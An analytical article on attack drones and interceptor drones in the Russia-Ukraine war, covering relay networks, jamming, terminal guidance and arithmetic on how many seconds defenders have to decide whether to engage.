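# Small attack drones, interceptor drones and the pressure to automate air defence

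## Small attack drones and the drones that hunt them

An interceptor drone is an uncrewed aircraft that destroys other drones in the air by ramming them or exploding beside them. Ukraine began using them in large numbers against Russia in 2024, when it was running short of anti-aircraft missiles, each of which could cost many times as much as the drone it shot down. Russia adopted them within a year. The drones they target are cheap and numerous, and some of them are now very fast. Some officers, officials and manufacturers have concluded that people can no longer keep up and that software has to take over more of the work of finding, choosing and hitting targets. How sound that conclusion is depends first on which kind of drone is attacking.

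### The types of drone

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small drone, usually with four rotors, that a pilot steers using live video from its camera. In war, the pilot usually loads it with explosives and flies it into the target. Watling and Bronk (2024), in *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, note that the term properly refers to a way of navigating that needs a person at the controls. An effective FPV drone can cost as little as $500 to build, according to Toporkova's *Drone-On-Drone War*, an article for the state-backed Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. At that price, armies use them like ammunition. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, in *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026), put the country's production capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year and credited them with over 60 per cent of Russian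 losses in 2025.

Speed varies with build and load, and range has grown. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), in *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects of battlefield air interdiction*, described Russian tactical drones, including FPVs, as a threat to a highway 25 to 54 kilometres behind the front. Relay drones can extend a drone's range by passing the radio signal between it and its pilot. Fibre-optic FPV drones send video and receive commands through a thin glass cable instead of by radio. The cable unwinds as the drone flies, and its length limits the drone's range.

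Reconnaissance drones are small winged aircraft that circle for hours and send back pictures used to find targets for artillery, missiles and other drones. Russia's Orlan-10, ZALA and SuperCam models fly at roughly 100 to 160 km/h at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, according to Toporkova. In August 2023, Watling and Bronk saw between 1,000 and 1,300 of them a day on Ukrainian tracking systems, some as far from the front as Kyiv.

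Shahed-type drones, which Iran designed and Russia now builds under the name Geran, are larger. They follow a planned route for hundreds of kilometres and explode on a fixed target. The propeller versions reach 185 km/h, according to N1's *Ukrajinci razvili novi dron za borbu protiv najbržih ruskih letjelica*. The newest jet version, the Geran-5, reaches about 600 km/h, and an analyst quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *New interceptor drone destroys two Russian Geran-5 drones in first week* compared it to a cheap cruise missile. C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) put the cost of a Shahed at $35,000, a figure from an American think tank, while UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine started 2026 with record anti-Shahed drone production* put it at $100,000 or more.

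The interceptors cost far less than either, with published prices from about $1,000 to $5,000. The Sting, a bullet-shaped craft with four rotors from the Ukrainian group Wild Hornets, flies at over 300 km/h and operates up to about 25 kilometres away, as C4ISRNET reported. DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026) relays a speed of around 350 km/h for a rival, the P1-SUN. Some designers trade speed for range. Butterworth-Hayes lists one model that flies at 326 km/h within a radius of 20 kilometres and a prototype that flies at 240 km/h within 45 kilometres. An interceptor flying at 300 km/h gains almost two kilometres a minute when it chases a propeller-driven Shahed from behind, but it cannot catch the faster Geran-5 that way.

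### Why an FPV drone is hard to stop

Watling and Bronk say the hard part of stopping drones is seeing them early enough everywhere they might come, not destroying any particular one.

Air defence radars filter out slow objects because there are so many of them. If the crew widens the filter to catch a small, slow drone, the screen fills with false returns that they have to sort through. The Australian defence magazine ADBR calculated that a small attack drone's radar echo falls within the range of a flock of geese, so an operator who filters out birds risks filtering out the drone too. Infrared cameras do not solve this problem, because small electric motors give off little heat and cameras that search the sky have a short range, which fog, rain or dust shortens further.

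Low flight makes detection harder, because nearly every sensor needs a clear line of sight and a drone approaching behind trees or buildings stays hidden until it emerges. A radar with a nominal range of several kilometres may therefore first detect the drone at a few hundred metres. The pilot of an FPV drone can also change course until the last moment, so a prediction of its position is out of date within seconds. A Shahed-type drone, by contrast, generally flies straight from one programmed point to the next, so a defender who has watched it for a minute knows roughly where it will be a minute later.

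An attacker who loses a $500 drone can afford to send another, while the defender has to protect every truck, trench and gun that such a drone might reach. Most FPV drones transmit video by radio all the way to the target, so a defender can detect them with a radio receiver. Fibre-optic versions avoid this because they send the video through a cable.

### One interception, step by step

Military writers call the stages of a defence the engagement sequence: detect, track, identify, decide, launch, steer, strike. In late 2025 Newsday carried an Associated Press account of a Ukrainian Sting crew setting up on frozen ground for a night's work, with antennas and sensors on a light stand and monitors in hard cases. Suppose a Shahed-type drone heads their way.

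First a sensor has to *detect* the target, which may be a radar or one of the many microphones that Ukraine has fixed to mobile phone towers to listen for engines. Repeated measurements then let the crew *track* its course, speed and height. To *identify* it, they work out what it is and whose it is, which often means comparing two or three sensors and using some judgement. Someone must *decide* whether to engage and with what. The crew *launches* the Sting, and the pilot *steers* it to the patch of sky that the radar indicates and looks for the target on a screen. A Canadian volunteer who does this work told Toporkova it is like looking for a needle in a haystack. The *strike* is a collision or a detonation at close range.

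In *Countering the Swarm*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) add a last step, in which the defenders check whether the target is down and decide whether to try again. They describe the whole process as taking place under "extreme time pressure", but they also write that the decisions usually take "a matter of minutes". That is much longer than the seconds cited in arguments for automation, and the difference comes largely from the type of drone and the distance at which the defender first sees it. Sensing and flight take a fixed share of the available time, and the rest is the decision window.

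The steps can overlap. C4ISRNET reported that Ukrainian crews launch some interceptors as soon as a sensor detects something, then make the decision while the craft is climbing. They have little time to do this because interceptors carry small batteries and have only a few minutes to reach a target, as Yan (2026) noted in *The Battle for the "Small Sky"*.

Interceptors are one of several defences against small attack drones. Another is jamming, which soldiers call a "soft kill". A jammer transmits radio noise or false signals to break a drone's control, video or navigation link, and the drone may then crash, drift or return home. A "hard kill" destroys the drone physically with a missile, a gun, a net or another drone. Some drones have few signals to jam. A Shahed on a planned route needs no pilot's signal, although jammers can attack its satellite navigation. A fibre-optic FPV drone has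 no radio link to break, so defenders need to stop it physically, though not necessarily with something that flies. *In Ukraine, the "Chahar" barrier was created*, published by UNN in September 2026, describes an automated barrier that detects the drone by sound and moves hooks to tear its cable. The developers claim that it responds within one second and has a 95 per cent chance of severing the cable after contact. One set covers 100 metres.

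### How the interceptors came about

The first recorded fight between two drones in this war dates from October 2022, but for more than a year such encounters were improvised. FPV pilots who had learned to hit vehicles tried to hit reconnaissance drones instead. In April 2024 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, opened a competition for purpose-built interceptors. According to Defence24's *Race for the skies*, these had to engage targets flying at up to 150 km/h and up to 1,500 metres, take data from outside sensors, and suit mass production. The target specifications closely match an Orlan-10, not an FPV drone at treetop height. By Toporkova's account, Brave1 also wanted the interceptor to pursue and strike its target automatically, so automation was part of the brief from the start, well before jet-powered drones made speed the main reason for it.

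That summer, Ukrainian crews went after the ZALA drones that find targets for the Lancet, a Russian attack drone that hunts artillery. Recorded Lancet strikes fell from 180 in August 2024 to 24 in November, according to Serhii Sternenko, an activist who raises money for drones. Other causes may have contributed, but the link is plausible because a Lancet crew has little to aim at without a scout drone. Yan dates the first Russian footage of the same tactic to April 2025. By the end of that year Rubicon, Russia's leading drone unit, claimed to have downed more than 1,300 Ukrainian reconnaissance drones.

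In 2025 Ukraine turned the method against the Shaheds. In April it showed an interceptor that flew at 200 km/h and had destroyed more than 20 Shaheds, and specialised models such as the Sting and the P1-SUN went from prototype to mass production within months. The National Security and Defense Council's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) put the year's output at 100,000 interceptors from more than 20 companies. By late April 2026 the army had received twice as many interceptors as in all of 2025, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, quoted in Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine doubled all of 2025's interceptor drones in just four months* (2026).

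### Shaheds and scouts, seldom FPVs

Nearly all the published results of this effort concern Shahed-type and reconnaissance drones. The council presented its 100,000 interceptors as a defence against Shaheds. An adviser to the defence ministry praised the P1-SUN in April 2026, and the figure in NV's *P1-Sun interceptors shot down over 3,000 Shahed drones in 2026* (2026) was also a count of Shaheds. The most detailed open collection, Tochnyi's *FPV interceptions of Russian UAVs*, covers 870 interceptions from published videos, 850 of them of reconnaissance models and 20 of strike models. It includes only winged drones by design, so it can't be used to judge whether FPV drones are shot down or how often attempts succeed. It also counts every filmed approach as a hit.

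The largest official figure is harder to interpret. Fedorov said that interceptors downed more than 33,000 Russian drones "of various types" in March 2026. Defence24 puts Russian launches of Shahed-type drones at about 41,500 in the first seven months of the year, or about 5,900 a month, so most of the 33,000 must have been other types. These may well have included FPV drones, but Fedorov gave no breakdown. Ukraine's commander-in-chief had reported only about 1,500 interceptor kills for February, so the two men were almost certainly counting different things.

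In February 2026 Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka, who commands a Ukrainian ground-robot unit, told Rozouvan, for *DDAC 2026*, that he was still looking for an "anti-FPV solution which is moving and has autonomy". Evidence from the hunt for Shaheds therefore has to be applied to FPV drones with care, since a Shahed may cross hundreds of kilometres of watched airspace before it arrives, while an FPV drone may cross only one field.

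### The argument for automation

People want more automation for different reasons. Andrii Lavrenovych of General Cherry, a Ukrainian company that makes interceptors, told Newsday's reporters that drones must become fully autonomous so that crews need not go near the front. His argument is about the crews' survival and would hold even if they had unlimited time to respond. Fedorov, now out of office and building interceptors himself, wants a craft that finds and destroys Russian drones without an operator, as Interfax-Ukraine reported in *Former Defense Minister showcases combat results of new interceptor drone*. The argument from speed is more far-reaching because, if it is right, human control itself is the weak point. If all four of its premises hold, a defence that waits for a person to approve each engagement will fail where an automatic one would have succeeded.

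1. **The attack leaves only seconds.** Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reported that faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds. The figure concerns guns and long-range drones, and says nothing directly about interceptors or FPVs.

2. **People need longer than that.** The comparison of sensors and the judgement that go into a sound identification take time, and so does the search for a small shape on a screen. How much time is a matter for measurement.

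3. **The defender cannot gain the time in any other way.** Pettyjohn told Breaking Defense that the initial detection determines how long a defender has to engage, which suggests that an earlier detection would buy some of the time back. A commander in Lazar's Group, one of Ukraine's most effective interceptor units, told C4ISRNET that what his crews needed was better radar. He added that they mostly flew by hand because the AI features sometimes did not work.

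4. **Machines identify targets well enough.** In October 2026 a spokesman for Ukraine's Air Force said that artificial intelligence had "eliminated human error" in new automatic gun turrets, as the Kyiv Independent reported in *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones*. He was talking about aim. A turret that hits what it points at may still be pointing at the wrong drone.

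## Radio relays, jamming and the loss of the pilot's link

Besides speed, the risk of losing the pilot's link is a reason to hand part of a drone's flight to software. A pilot who has lost the video picture cannot steer, however much time is left before the drone reaches its target. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the link to the operator a "tether" and treats it as the critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. Jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut it. Armies get round this by putting a relay in the air, replacing the radio with a cable, or letting software fly the last stretch. Relays and cables leave the pilot in control, so a lost link does not by itself make automation necessary.

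### Why a low drone loses its signal

FPV drones mostly use radio frequencies that travel in nearly straight lines. Anything solid between the pilot's antenna and the drone weakens the signal, and beyond a distance called the radio horizon, the Earth's curve puts the ground in the way. Over smooth ground, this distance is roughly 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With the pilot's antenna on a 10-metre mast and the drone 10 metres up, the limit is about 26 kilometres. Between the same drone and a relay 300 metres up, it is about 84 kilometres.

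Both figures are upper limits, and real equipment often falls well short of them. RSI Europe, a Lithuanian company that makes antennas and relays for FPV drones, says its ground antenna reaches up to 25 kilometres in open terrain, but it expects 3 to 5 kilometres in Lithuania's wooded hills. By its estimate, a single hill can cut the range by 20 to 80 per cent, and a forested hill usually reduces it more than bare rock does because trees absorb radio energy.

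A ridge is most likely to block the radio link when the drone is flying low behind it. Suppose a 50-metre ridge stands 5 kilometres in front of a pilot whose antenna is 10 metres high. A straight line from the antenna over the crest continues to rise, and is 58 metres above the ground one kilometre past the ridge. A drone below that height has no direct path to the pilot. Since FPV pilots normally descend to hit targets on the ground, the picture tends to fail at the end of the flight, when they need it most. From a relay 300 metres above the pilot, the line over the same crest slopes downwards and meets the ground a kilometre behind the ridge. The pilot would still lose a drone flying low within that kilometre, but the relay would have a direct path to any drone farther away.

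The developer of a Russian relay drone, quoted in Defense Mirror's *Russia Develops Drone to Amplify Signals of Attack, Reconnaissance UAVs*, compared it to a communications tower, though the drone needs a battery and its own operator. RSI Europe, which sells a relay kit and so has an interest in promoting relays, says they have nevertheless become the dominant practice where the front line moves. Ukrainian units already use the company's kit in combat, according to EDR Magazine's *RSI Europe launches the Drone Repeater Kit, a field-tested airborne retransmission system* (2026). Ukrainian drone channels claim that relays make FPV operations three to five times more effective in obstructed terrain, and Forbes reported a doubling, but RSI Europe calls both figures anecdotal. It expects little difference in reach in open country.

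### What relays change for the defender

The cable between a ground antenna and the pilot is usually about 50 metres long, so anyone who spots the mast knows roughly where the pilot is. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes how Russian forces systematically look for Ukrainian drone pilots, radars and jammers and then shell or bomb them, partly to push the pilots back from the front and so shorten their reach. Relays partly counter this by letting the crew sit in a gully or cellar further back, while the relay hovers perhaps a kilometre away. An enemy who sees the relay has not yet found the crew, but may be able to follow the relay back to them.

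Relays also extend the range of attacks. In October 2025 ISW described Russian carrier drones, larger aircraft that bring FPV drones part of the way to their targets. It said they let Russian forces strike supply traffic up to 20 to 25 kilometres behind the front. It also cited a Russian military blogger who had seen Ukraine's heavy multicopters carry FPV drones and relay their signals.

The larger change has been the spread of mesh networks, in which each drone's radio can pass on signals for the others and the network chooses the route. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (2025) described Russia building such a network in November 2025, with single links of 100 kilometres or more. In February 2026 SpaceX blocked the unauthorised Starlink satellite terminals that Russian forces had been using to control drones, and mesh radios became the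 main substitute. They also turned up that month on the Molniya, a cheap winged attack drone, as UNN's *Russian forces are installing mesh modems on Molniya attack drones* reported. TechRadar's *Chinese-made mesh modems are giving Russian drones longer-range control over Ukraine* mentions traces of mesh radios from as early as 2024, so the block sped up a change already under way.

Much of what the public knows about these networks comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as "Flash" who advised Ukraine's defence minister and later its president. In April 2026 Shahed-type drones attacked his house near Kyiv. By his account in Focus' *РФ дистанционно управляет "Шахедами", летящими на Киев и Полтаву*, two of them circled at about 2.2 kilometres and relayed signals while two others flew at the house. He estimated that a link from that height could reach about 200 kilometres, which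 pointed to a control station on Russian soil. The horizon formula gives just over 190 kilometres before allowing for the height of the Russian masts, so his arithmetic is sound. He listed Kyiv, Poltava, Dnipro and Odesa among the cities within reach, according to NV's *Ukraine warns of Russian drones using relay networks for long-range attacks*.

Beskrestnov is not a neutral witness, since in September he publicly blamed the former commander-in-chief for a year without systematic work on countering mesh radios, as Telegraf's *Дроны летят из России умными "роями"* reported. But Russian footage supports the main point. On 29 September 2026 Russian forces released video of a strike on a Kyiv business centre. The attacking drone filmed it and kept transmitting despite the jammers around the city. In Kyiv Independent's *Very difficult to defeat*, Beskrestnov says a jet-powered Geran-5 made the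 strike while a second jet drone circled at nearly three kilometres, filming the attack and relaying the signal. A ministry source told the paper that such drones now operate "essentially like FPV drones". The difference between a Shahed on a fixed route and a piloted FPV drone is therefore narrowing, at least where Russia can keep a relay in the air.

### Whether shooting down the relay stops the attack

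One relay can serve several attack drones. Volunteers who examined a Russian drone that Ukrainian troops had shot down concluded that it had probably passed signals to Molniya and Lancet strike drones, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Defense Forces Discovered a Drone Likely to Serve as a Repeater*. RSI Europe acknowledges that when a crew depends on a single relay, losing it stops all flying until a spare is up. A defender can therefore stop attacks by hitting that relay, without finding any of the attack drones.

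A mesh weakens this tactic. If one radio is lost, the network can send the signal through another within range. Michael Bohnert, a researcher at the American institute RAND, told the Kyiv Independent that an enemy might blow up one or two of ten ground transmitters and the signal would still get through. But every extra relay adds delay and leaves less capacity for video. Mark Hay, who runs a defence communications company, told the same paper that the Chinese radio found on Russian drones can support up to 63 relay steps. In April, Beskrestnov put the practical maximum at two or three, because with more the picture arrives too slowly to fly by.

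A chain has so few relays that losing one may end several attacks, though if enough others are overhead it may only make the video worse. One strike, on the Security Service's headquarters in Kyiv, may not have used a relay drone at all. Beskrestnov argued that the attacking drone had connected to a radio hidden in the city, since he knew of no other Shahed in the air at the time. Hay thought this was technically possible, but nobody has publicly shown the device.

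### Time to decide about a relay

A relay has to stay in the air for as long as the attack it supports. RSI Europe says a small quadcopter can hover for about 20 minutes, and larger or winged aircraft can stay up longer. Crews who fear discovery fly the relay for less time, so the defender cannot count on the full 20 minutes. Even so, a defender who finds a hovering relay usually has time to look at it, compare sensors, ask a neighbouring unit whether it is theirs and still send something to hit it. RSI Europe's product manager mentions a video of an FPV drone attacking a relay, in which a pilot steered the FPV drone to the end over a fibre-optic cable.

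The relay over Kyiv was a harder target because few interceptors can climb to three kilometres and catch a jet. The defenders needed a better interceptor or a closer launch site, and faster decisions would not have made up for lacking both. The relay was flying in circles, so they could have spent a minute identifying it.

An FPV drone in its final approach, unlike a relay, leaves no time for a person to decide. If its speed justifies letting a machine decide, that applies only to the attacker and not to the relay supporting it, even when both are small quadcopters of similar build. An army that sets its interceptors to engage everything in a sector automatically is therefore going further than the argument from speed supports. Relays also matter to that argument's third premise, that the defender cannot gain time in any other way. Each relay shot down early, with a person deciding, may spare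 the defence several hurried engagements later.

### Jamming and the case for terminal guidance

The pilot's signal is weak by the time it reaches a distant drone, so a jammer close to the drone can easily drown it out. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* described jamming and false signals as the only efficient defence against drones earlier in the war. Russian units carry portable jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or gun, according to Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers, officials and manufacturers. Larger stations reach further. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months from late 2024, came home "a bit disillusioned",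 partly because jamming so often threw the drones off course. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, presents his experience as the low point before terminal guidance spread.

With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone until the target is in view, then selects and confirms it on the screen. Software tracks the target in the camera image and steers the drone towards it. The pilot can make small corrections while the radio still works, but the drone can continue without it. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that one widely used Ukrainian module takes control for the last 400 to 500 metres. That distance is longer than the radius of a portable jammer, so the pilot has usually chosen the target before the jamming begins.

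The drone needs this software because it will lose the pilot's signal in the last few hundred metres, not because the pilot is short of time. The pilot may have watched a parked truck for ten minutes before choosing it. The two problems overlap in one case, when a slow link itself creates a shortage of time. Bondar's interviewees described video delays of two to three seconds, long enough for a fast vehicle to leave the spot where the pilot sees it. Software on board avoids this delay because the video no longer has to travel to the pilot. The software then takes over the steering, while the pilot still chooses the target.

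Once the link is lost, the pilot cannot call the drone off, whatever comes into view. A person has still chosen the target, but only based on what the screen showed before the signal failed. Interceptors have since adopted the same guidance, and in the version that *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works* describes, the operator confirms the target by eye and presses a button. Lange (2026), in *The Three Developments Pushing Autonomy in UAVs*, describes a version in which the software locks on to whatever it classes as a target drone with enough confidence, and attacks if the connection breaks before the pilot has given the command. A lost link can therefore leave the final decision to software that was an aid to steering, without anyone having argued that the pilot was too slow.

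### What terminal guidance does to hit rates

Bondar's success rates for small, cheap FPV drones are the most quoted. Frontline operators told her that most missions had only a 10 to 15 per cent chance of success, and that highly skilled pilots managed 30 to 50 per cent. With software flying the final approach, she put the rate at 70 to 80 per cent, and one or two drones could do what had previously taken eight or nine. In these figures, a hit anywhere on a tank or trench counts as a success, even if it misses the weakest point.

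These figures do not come from a controlled comparison and are not entirely consistent. The study describes a three- to fourfold improvement, which fits a starting rate of about 20 per cent, but from 10 per cent the improvement would be at least sevenfold. The figures also combine the effects of lost links and poor flying. Skilled pilots presumably met much the same jamming as others, yet they hit two to five times as often, so the difficulty of flying the drone must have caused many of the failures. Software that takes over the last stretch of the flight helps with both problems, but no published figure shows how much of the gain comes from each.

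Later figures add only limited evidence. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, reports that accuracy rises from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent. This is so close to Bondar's range for skilled pilots that it may well be the same estimate repeated. The Fourth Law, the Ukrainian company that makes the module in Le Monde's report, says the module makes strikes two to four times more effective. Litnarovych reported the claim in September 2025, and EMPR's *Ukraine Unveils AI FPV Drone That Hits Without Signal* repeated it for a different drone in 2026. In the trials that RBC-Ukraine relayed, the first ten launches all hit, but that result is statistically compatible with a true hit rate of about 70 per cent, and a trial is easier than combat. Defence Matters points out that no third party has checked the makers' figures and that the makers have published nothing on false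 locks, where the software fixes on the wrong object.

Ukrainian forces have nonetheless adopted the technology widely. DroneXL (2026) reports that it was already standard across the FPV fleet by October 2025, and Axe describes it spreading in 2026 to winged drones that hunt supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Its popularity shows that crews find it useful, but not that the effect is large, because at around $70 a module even a modest improvement would pay for itself. The direction of the effect is well supported, but estimates of its size, especially the 80 per cent figure, still rest on interviews and sales material. All of this evidence concerns strikes on ground targets, so it is a poor guide to how often a guided interceptor hits another drone.

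Attackers also use guidance and relays together. CSIS names Russia's V2U as the drone that has come closest to full autonomy. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* reported that in February 2026 Beskrestnov published a picture of a mesh radio from a V2U. The radio allows real-time control, so the drone's users evidently want a person in touch with it when possible.

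### Fibre-optic control as the counter-example

A fibre-optic FPV drone avoids jamming without this software, and its pilot keeps a clear picture and can change his mind until impact. An interviewee from a Ukrainian drone unit told TWZ, an American defence site, that fibre lets his crews work "in total radio silence" and makes electronic warfare ineffective. He added that an unskilled pilot will lose a lot of these drones because the cable has its own peculiarities.

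Reported hit rates support his view. Oleksii Babenko, who founded the Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy, estimated in Militarnyi's *Vyriy Founder Compares Accuracy of Ukrainian and Russian Fiber Optic Drones* that 10 to 30 per cent of Ukrainian fibre-optic drones reach targets at up to 15 kilometres, and up to half do so with 10-kilometre spools. He put the Russian rate at 80 per cent at up to 20 kilometres, based on intercepted radio traffic. A manufacturer's estimate and an enemy's account of its own successes are both weak evidence. But if the Russian figure is roughly right, piloted fibre-optic drones match the best hit rates claimed for terminal guidance, with a person in control throughout. The low Ukrainian figures show that the cable alone does not guarantee such results, which Babenko says vary with the unit and the manufacturer.

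The largest test of fibre-optic drones came in Russia's Kursk region, part of which Ukrainian troops held until March 2025. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found from published strike videos that Russia had used a disproportionate share of its fibre-optic drones there. Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, many of them supply trucks, and the think tank credits the drones with helping to make Ukraine's position untenable. Published videos overstate success, and other weapons were also used. Even so, Ukraine has expanded its own supply. In under four months of 2026, its defence ministry delivered 92 per cent as many fibre-optic drones as in all of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front*.

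Range and speed remain the drawbacks of fibre-optic drones. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones fly 50 km on fiber optic cable* reports that one Ukrainian maker claims strikes at up to 50 kilometres. A more typical model, which came third in a recent Ukrainian ranking of strike drones, has 20 kilometres of cable and a top speed of 80 km/h. Euromaidan Press' *No radio signal, no way to jam it* prices it at about $2,000 with a thermal camera. The cable can also break, and Khomenko's *Ukraine Unveils Dual-Control FPV Drone That Stays Online* describes a Ukrainian drone with a backup radio channel that lets the pilot keep flying if it does.

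The cable makes both jammers and radio receivers useless to the defender, who can stop the drone only by physical means. Small Wars Journal's *C-UAS Operations* (2026) warns that a detection system without radar will miss such a drone almost completely. According to Watling, Russian units also use fibre-optic FPVs to hunt jammers, which exposes nearby troops to ordinary radio-controlled drones as well. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise* (2025) explains that some fibre-optic drones lie in wait on the ground for hours and take off only when a target appears. The operator can take his time, but the crew of the truck he is waiting for may get hardly any warning.

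Interceptors are usually radio-controlled too, so they can also lose the link to their pilots. The risk is lower for crews who hunt Shaheds over their own territory, because an interceptor that has climbed a kilometre or more normally has a clear line back to its pilot and is far from Russian ground jammers. Ukraine's own jammers are closer, and Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded the country's Unmanned Systems Forces at the time of Bondar's study, said that friendly jamming frequently interfered with Ukrainian drones. An interceptor that follows an FPV drone down behind a tree line loses its signal for the same reason the attacker would. The risk of losing the link is therefore a stronger reason for onboard guidance at low altitude over the front than elsewhere, but that is also where published evidence on interceptions is most limited.

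## How many seconds a defender has to decide

A pilot with a perfect video link can still run out of time. The argument for automation starts from the premise that an attack leaves only seconds to decide. Simple arithmetic can test that premise, because the time left for a decision depends on five quantities.

### The decision window

Imagine an attacker flying straight towards the spot where an interceptor is waiting to take off. A sensor first detects the attacker at a distance D. The defender wants to stop it before it comes closer than K, the keep-out distance, which allows for blast, falling debris and perhaps a second attempt. At a speed v, the attacker flies from D to K in (D − K)/v seconds, and the whole defence has to fit into that time. The sensor and its crew use s seconds to confirm that they have a real object on a steady course. The interceptor, flying out to meet the attacker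 at an average speed u, takes K/u seconds to reach the keep-out distance. What remains is the decision window, W:

W = (D − K)/v − s − K/u

A person or a program has those W seconds to identify the object and decide whether to engage it. The four cases below use illustrative round numbers, not measurements of any real system.

| Illustrative case | D | K | v | s | u | Decision window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
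| Shahed-type drone with propeller | 10 km | 2 km | 50 m/s | 10 s | 70 m/s | about 121 s |
| Shahed-type drone with jet engine | 10 km | 2 km | 110 m/s | 10 s | 70 m/s | about 34 s |
| FPV drone first seen at 1,000 m | 1,000 m | 200 m | 30 m/s | 3 s | 40 m/s | about 19 s |
| FPV drone first seen at 300 m | 300 m | 200 m | 30 m/s | 3 s | 40 m/s | about −5 s |

A speed of 50 m/s is 180 km/h, roughly that of a propeller-driven Shahed. At that speed the defender has two minutes to decide, long enough to check a second sensor and call a neighbouring unit. The jet flies at 110 m/s, or just under 400 km/h. In NDTV's *600 Km Per Hour Drones Launched In Waves*, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS gives 300 to 400 km/h as the cruising speed of the jet-powered Geran models. The jet is little more than twice as fast as the propeller drone, but it cuts the decision window by almost three-quarters because confirming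 the track and flying the interceptor out take 39 seconds in both cases.

For the fastest jet drones, the time to decide depends on which reported speed is correct. At the usual figure of 600 km/h for the Geran-5, a defender would have about nine seconds, on the same assumptions. Moskalenko (2026), in *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter*, gives more than 800 km/h. At that speed, the interceptor would arrive almost three seconds late even if the defender decided instantly.

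Real engagements usually leave the defender less time than this. The formula leaves out the time needed to launch the interceptor after the order, and the interceptor has further to fly if the attacker is heading for a target a kilometre to one side. The formula also describes a head-on interception, but Moskalenko describes Ukrainian crews approaching Shaheds from behind, which takes longer.

### When a faster decision helps

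A negative window means that the interceptor cannot reach the keep-out distance in time, however quickly anyone decides. If software approves an engagement with the FPV drone first seen at 300 metres as soon as the sensor confirms the track, three seconds have already passed and the drone is 210 metres away. The interceptor takes off and meets it three seconds later, about 120 metres from the launch point, which is 80 metres inside the keep-out distance. Even if the sensor confirmed the track instantly, the interceptor would reach the 200-metre line 1.7 seconds late. Automating the decision cannot make up for detecting the drone this late while the interceptor is still on the ground.

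A propeller-driven Shahed leaves plenty of time for either a person or a machine to decide. Automating the decision changes the outcome only when there is enough time for a machine but too little for a person. To have any chance against an FPV drone flying at 30 m/s, the defence in the table needs to detect it at least 440 metres away, or 740 metres away if a person takes ten seconds to decide. Automation would therefore change the outcome only for such drones first detected between 440 and 740 metres away.

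The width of this band is the attacker's speed multiplied by the time a person takes to decide. With a 20-second decision, the band would extend to 1,040 metres, so the defender would just fail to stop the FPV drone seen at 1,000 metres. For the jet-powered Shahed and a one-minute decision, it runs from about 6.2 to 12.8 kilometres. Faster attackers and slower decisions both strengthen the argument for automation, but only for drones that the sensors first detect inside the band.

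### What the crews report

The six-second figure Katola reported in September 2026 seems to come from Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, a reserve officer in Ukraine's air force who runs an air defence company. According to Glavcom's *Реактивні дрони фактично вивели мобільні вогневі групи з гри*, he told The Sunday Times that mobile gun crews have about 60 seconds to respond to an old Shahed and about six for a jet drone. This is an expert's estimate, and Glavcom mentions no timed trials to support it.

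The drone's higher speed explains only part of the drop from 60 seconds to six. The same article gives the old Shahed's speed as about 160 km/h and the fastest new drone's as up to 600 km/h, so the new one would cross in 16 seconds the stretch of sky that took the old one 60. The estimate of six seconds is still plausible, because a fixed delay would account for the rest. If a crew always spends about 14 seconds finding the target, a 74-second crossing leaves 60 seconds and a 20-second crossing leaves six. Jet drones also tend to fly higher, so less of their path is within a machine gun's range.

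Soldiers near Kyiv gave similar numbers in The Kyiv Independent's *With Kyiv's air defense crews as they race to keep up* (2026), which was based on two days with the crews. A machine-gunner said he had five seconds to fire at a drone as much as he could. A soldier with an Igla, a shoulder-fired missile that homes in on heat, said some targets crossed his unit's area in as little as 20 seconds.

By that point others have made most of the decision to shoot. A command post gives the crew its orders and the drone's direction, altitude and distance, and the crew fires only within set sectors to avoid hitting civilians or friendly aircraft. The gunner's five seconds are for aiming and shooting, so they don't measure how long anyone has to decide whether to shoot.

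Late detection can leave a crew with six seconds even against a slower drone, and crews were also giving this figure before jets became common. In May 2025 Oleksiy, who commanded a mobile unit north-west of Kyiv, said in The Kyiv Independent's *How Russia's Shahed drones are getting more dangerous* that at low altitude his crew had "something like five or six seconds" to find, target and destroy a Shahed. The drones he described came in as low as 100 metres, where ground radar locates them poorly, and he asked for more radar that can see over the horizon. Speed may have played a part, since his team had already recorded one jet-powered Shahed at 477 km/h. But Russia used only about 180 jet drones in all of 2025, according to Magyar Hírlap's *Oroszország új sugárhajtású drónjai védelmi problémát jelentenek Ukrajnának* (2026).

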